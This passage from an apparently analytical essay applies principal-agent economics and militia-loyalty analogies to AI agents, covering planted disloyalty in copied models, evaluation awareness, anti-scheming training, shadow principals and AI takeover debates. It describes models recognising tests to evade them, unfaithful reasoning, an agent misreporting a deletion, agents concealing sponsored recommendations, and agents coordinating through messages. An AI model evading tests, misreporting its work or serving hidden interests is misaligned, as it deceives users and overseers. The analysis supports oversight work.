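The calculation for a militia of fifty assumed that each recruit had a 2% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. Suppose the officials instead run fifty copies of one AI model, and there is a 2% chance that someone planted a disloyalty in it. The average number of disloyal members is one in both cases, but the AI copies would be either all loyal or all disloyal.

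| | 50 independent recruits | 50 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one disloyal | 64% | 2% |
| More than five disloyal | 0.05% | 2% |
| All 50 disloyal | Practically 0% | 2% |
| At least one disloyal after the officials' original check | 20% | 0.45% |

Copies are much safer than separate recruits when a single traitor could do all the harm. If the group is worth 10 when everyone is loyal and −40 when anyone isn't, fifty unchecked recruits are worth about −21.8 on average, while fifty copies are worth 9. Copies also take less work to vet because one check covers all of them, so the officials can make that check fifty times as thorough for the same total effort.

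The advantage disappears if fifty traitors can do far more harm than one. The state would do better without the copies if a betrayal by all fifty would cause a loss of more than 490. A betrayal on that scale was too unlikely to matter with recruits, but with copies it is as likely as any betrayal at all.

Redundancy therefore loses much of its value. Lamport and colleagues showed that a group of fifty could reach agreement despite sixteen traitors. A group of fifty copies of one agent has either no traitors or fifty, so voting gives no protection against a planted disloyalty, though it still helps with random errors. Cheong and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who tested 14 leading agents and found that an agent able to solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three runs is wrong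 2.8% of the time. Officials who see the copies agree may wrongly take this reliability as evidence of loyalty.

Using models from three developers could restore some independence. If each model has a separate 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that two or more are is about 0.12%, so a majority vote is much safer than relying on one model. But the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 5.9%, so mixing models makes sense for judging a report but is a mistake if each model gets the list of informants. The developers may also have used similar data or the same contractors, which would make the models less independent than they look.

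A hostile letter is a different danger because it can redirect one copy without affecting the others. But an enemy who finds wording that works on one copy can send it to the rest. The officials can slow this down by limiting how many copies read the same outside mail.

### Testing a model before relying on it

Officials can copy a model, tell the copy that the war has reached its decisive day, and see what it does, which they can't do with the commander. They can also give the same report to a thousand copies, change only the name of the general it concerns, and compare the answers. Each copy starts with no memory of the others. Kolt, who is sceptical about monitoring, accepts that AI agents can keep detailed records automatically and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people.

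Sobel's result that a patient enemy's good service reveals nothing might not hold for AI models. Such an enemy waits until the stakes are highest before it lies. The officials could stage that occasion for an AI model beforehand, at no real risk, and a disloyal model that believed the occasion was real would lie and reveal its disloyalty.

The usefulness of the test then depends on whether the model can recognise it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is disloyal, and that a loyal model always passes.

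| Chance that a disloyal model recognises the test | Chance of disloyalty after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

Repeating the test with a thousand copies doesn't help if they all notice the same clue.

Models can often notice such clues. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the accuracy index used earlier for the polygraph, where 0.5 is chance. Newer models may well do better.

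In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models' outputs also mentioned being tested more often, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

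The same finding suggests making real work and tests look alike as a precaution, because a disloyal model that can't tell them apart has to behave well in both. Relying on this would be risky for the most sensitive work, where a single wrong guess by the officials about what the model has noticed could expose every informant.

Looking inside the model is of limited help. Kolt notes that developers can read the intermediate reasoning an agent writes down, but Cheong and colleagues cite several studies showing that this reasoning can leave out what actually determined the answer. Even a loyal agent's report on itself can be wrong. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, an agent said it had deleted some names, but it had removed them from a permanent file while they remained in its current session. The activity log would have been better evidence than the agent's assurance.

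The results of vetting a model can also stay valid for longer. Earlier, the officials had to stop relying on a militia thirteen months after vetting it because the enemy might have won it over in that time. A model whose parameters stay the same keeps whatever loyalty it had, and officials who run it on their own computers can confirm that nobody has altered the file. They still have to check what it has read and stored since it was vetted. If the developer runs the model for them, they depend on the developer to tell them when it changes.

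A principal could learn much more about a model than about a militia, but the developer usually has the best access to the model and may have its own interests.

### When several parties shape one agent

A militia commander might serve two paymasters who each had to influence him from outside, whereas the parties behind an AI agent help shape the agent itself. Cheong and colleagues list these parties as the company that trains the model, the company that runs it, the developer that builds a product around it, and the user who gives it a task. They argue that agency law, which expects one principal and one agent, doesn't fit this arrangement.

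Some legal scholars call the parties behind the scenes "shadow principals". Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, count developers, platforms and advertisers among them. Such a party is a hidden controller if its interests override the user's without the user knowing. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with shadow principals, but wants to adapt that law rather than abandon it.

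In an example from Riedl and Desai, you ask an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. It finds the item at $450 and at $425, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. You are pleased to have paid less than your limit, and you never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the *duty of loyalty*, the legal duty to act only for the principal's benefit when working for the principal.

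Cheong and colleagues report that when Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as shopping advisers, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models misled users mostly by omitting information, which is hard to detect from a single answer.

Bernheim and Whinston's theory of common agency is still useful here, because it predicts that a principal who doesn't know about a competing offer will lose out. If the user finds out about such an offer, he can't respond by improving his own, as the principals in their theory do, but he can switch to another agent.

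Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and should train models for it. Developers mostly train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and an agent could meet a loose version of all three and still buy the $450 item.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would instead place a duty of loyalty on the companies. Software can't owe a legal duty or pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on developers under existing agency law, which requires the principal to have direct control over the agent, so the brief calls for legislation. It would require companies to do four things:

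- disclose business relationships that could influence the agent's decisions
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests
- use the data the agent collects only for the user's task, unless the user agrees to something else
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

The duty would apply only to what the user had delegated, and would start in fields such as health care and finance.

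Private lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce it. If an agent overcharges a million people by $25 each, the company and its partners gain $25 million, but few of those people would notice, and none would have much reason to sue over $25. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want federal regulators to receive reports of harmful incidents. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would require companies that provide AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense.

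Too much loyalty to the user would also cause problems. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent which ignored its developer's safety rules to please its user would be an "AI henchman". Kolt also objects to "single-minded loyalty", because an agent's work affects people who never hired it. The law already deals with human agents who serve several people. A trustee, for example, may have to treat all the beneficiaries impartially. Another solution is to get every principal's consent, which Kolt thinks would be impractical for a system with millions of users.

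A buyer therefore cannot expect a commercial AI system to behave like the loyal type of militia, whose commander follows the state's orders whenever they conflict with someone else's. The developer's rules will override the buyer's instructions in some cases, and often they should. If the developer publishes those rules, it is at least not a *hidden* controller, and officials can work out beforehand which tasks the rules affect. A duty of loyalty would help by exposing commercial influences. It would do little to deter a hostile state from tampering with the model, though it could give the developer another reason to look for tampering.

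AI agents can also delegate to other agents. Kolt explains that a human agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint another agent, except in an emergency when the two can't communicate. American officials learned during the Afghan war how much control they could lose by letting Pakistan choose who received their weapons. The lesson also holds for an AI system that hands tasks to other systems, and it is easier to apply because officials can block the system from delegating.

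### Are smarter agents more dangerous?

Economists and AI researchers have argued for several years about whether the literature on agents is reassuring. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, people gradually lose control, and some systems seek influence for themselves.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this contradicts a large body of research. Economists measure part of the cost of relying on agents by *agency rents*, which are what agents earn beyond the amount needed to hire them because the principal can't see everything they know and do. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and suspects the king would be better off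 with cleverer ones.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong answered with a list of child rulers whose advisers deposed them. He thinks economists find modest losses because they study countries with strong institutions, which punish agents who go too far.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute in more detail and concluded that the research provides little evidence either way. They asked Christiano, who said his scenario didn't require unusually high rents. In it, AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use them against people. Principal-agent models estimate what an agent earns, but not how it uses those earnings. They therefore leave out the kind of danger Sudan's army faced when the militia it had helped build up became strong enough to fight it.

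They also point out that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many fears about AI concern actions that nobody foresaw, and a model that leaves those actions out can't be used to show that they won't happen. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

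Economists also rarely study a principal who is less intelligent than the agent. Carlier and Davidson searched for such work and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Hanson has argued that existing models of this kind don't show huge extra rents, but two papers are a weak basis for reassurance, especially since small changes in assumptions can completely change results in this field.

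Carlier and Davidson were more optimistic on one point. Because AI systems are easy to copy, a principal could make many agents compete for the same job and pay very little. But Hanson lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency problems worse, and copies of one model can coordinate easily as well as compete. Competition between them could keep their price low, but it wouldn't reveal a loyalty they all share, just as Ho's scheme of hiring two spies fails if one enemy controls both.

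Later events support parts of each argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did something the company hadn't planned for, the kind of case Carlier and Davidson said the models leave out. The agents also left each other messages, so Hanson was right to worry about coordination. His advice to wait until people knew more about powerful AI is less persuasive now that there are real incidents to study. But the companies involved could still investigate and respond, which fits his view of agents working within strong institutions.

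Hanson assumes that the losses from relying on agents grow roughly in line with the benefits. If a more capable militia were worth 20 when loyal and −80 when rival-controlled, instead of 10 and −40, the break-even chance of rival control would still be 20%. If the gain doubled but the loss rose fourfold, to 160, it would fall to 11%. People who worry about capable AI agents usually expect the loss to grow faster than the benefit, because an agent with more ways to act also has more ways to do harm that nobody has thought to block, but neither side has measured how the two grow.

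Carlier and Davidson suggest that the history of rulers killed by their own guards may be a better guide than most of economics. A guard is dangerous because he has to carry a weapon and stand close to the king to protect him. Similarly, the officials' AI system needs the list of informants to do its job, and a more capable system could do more with the list whichever side it served.
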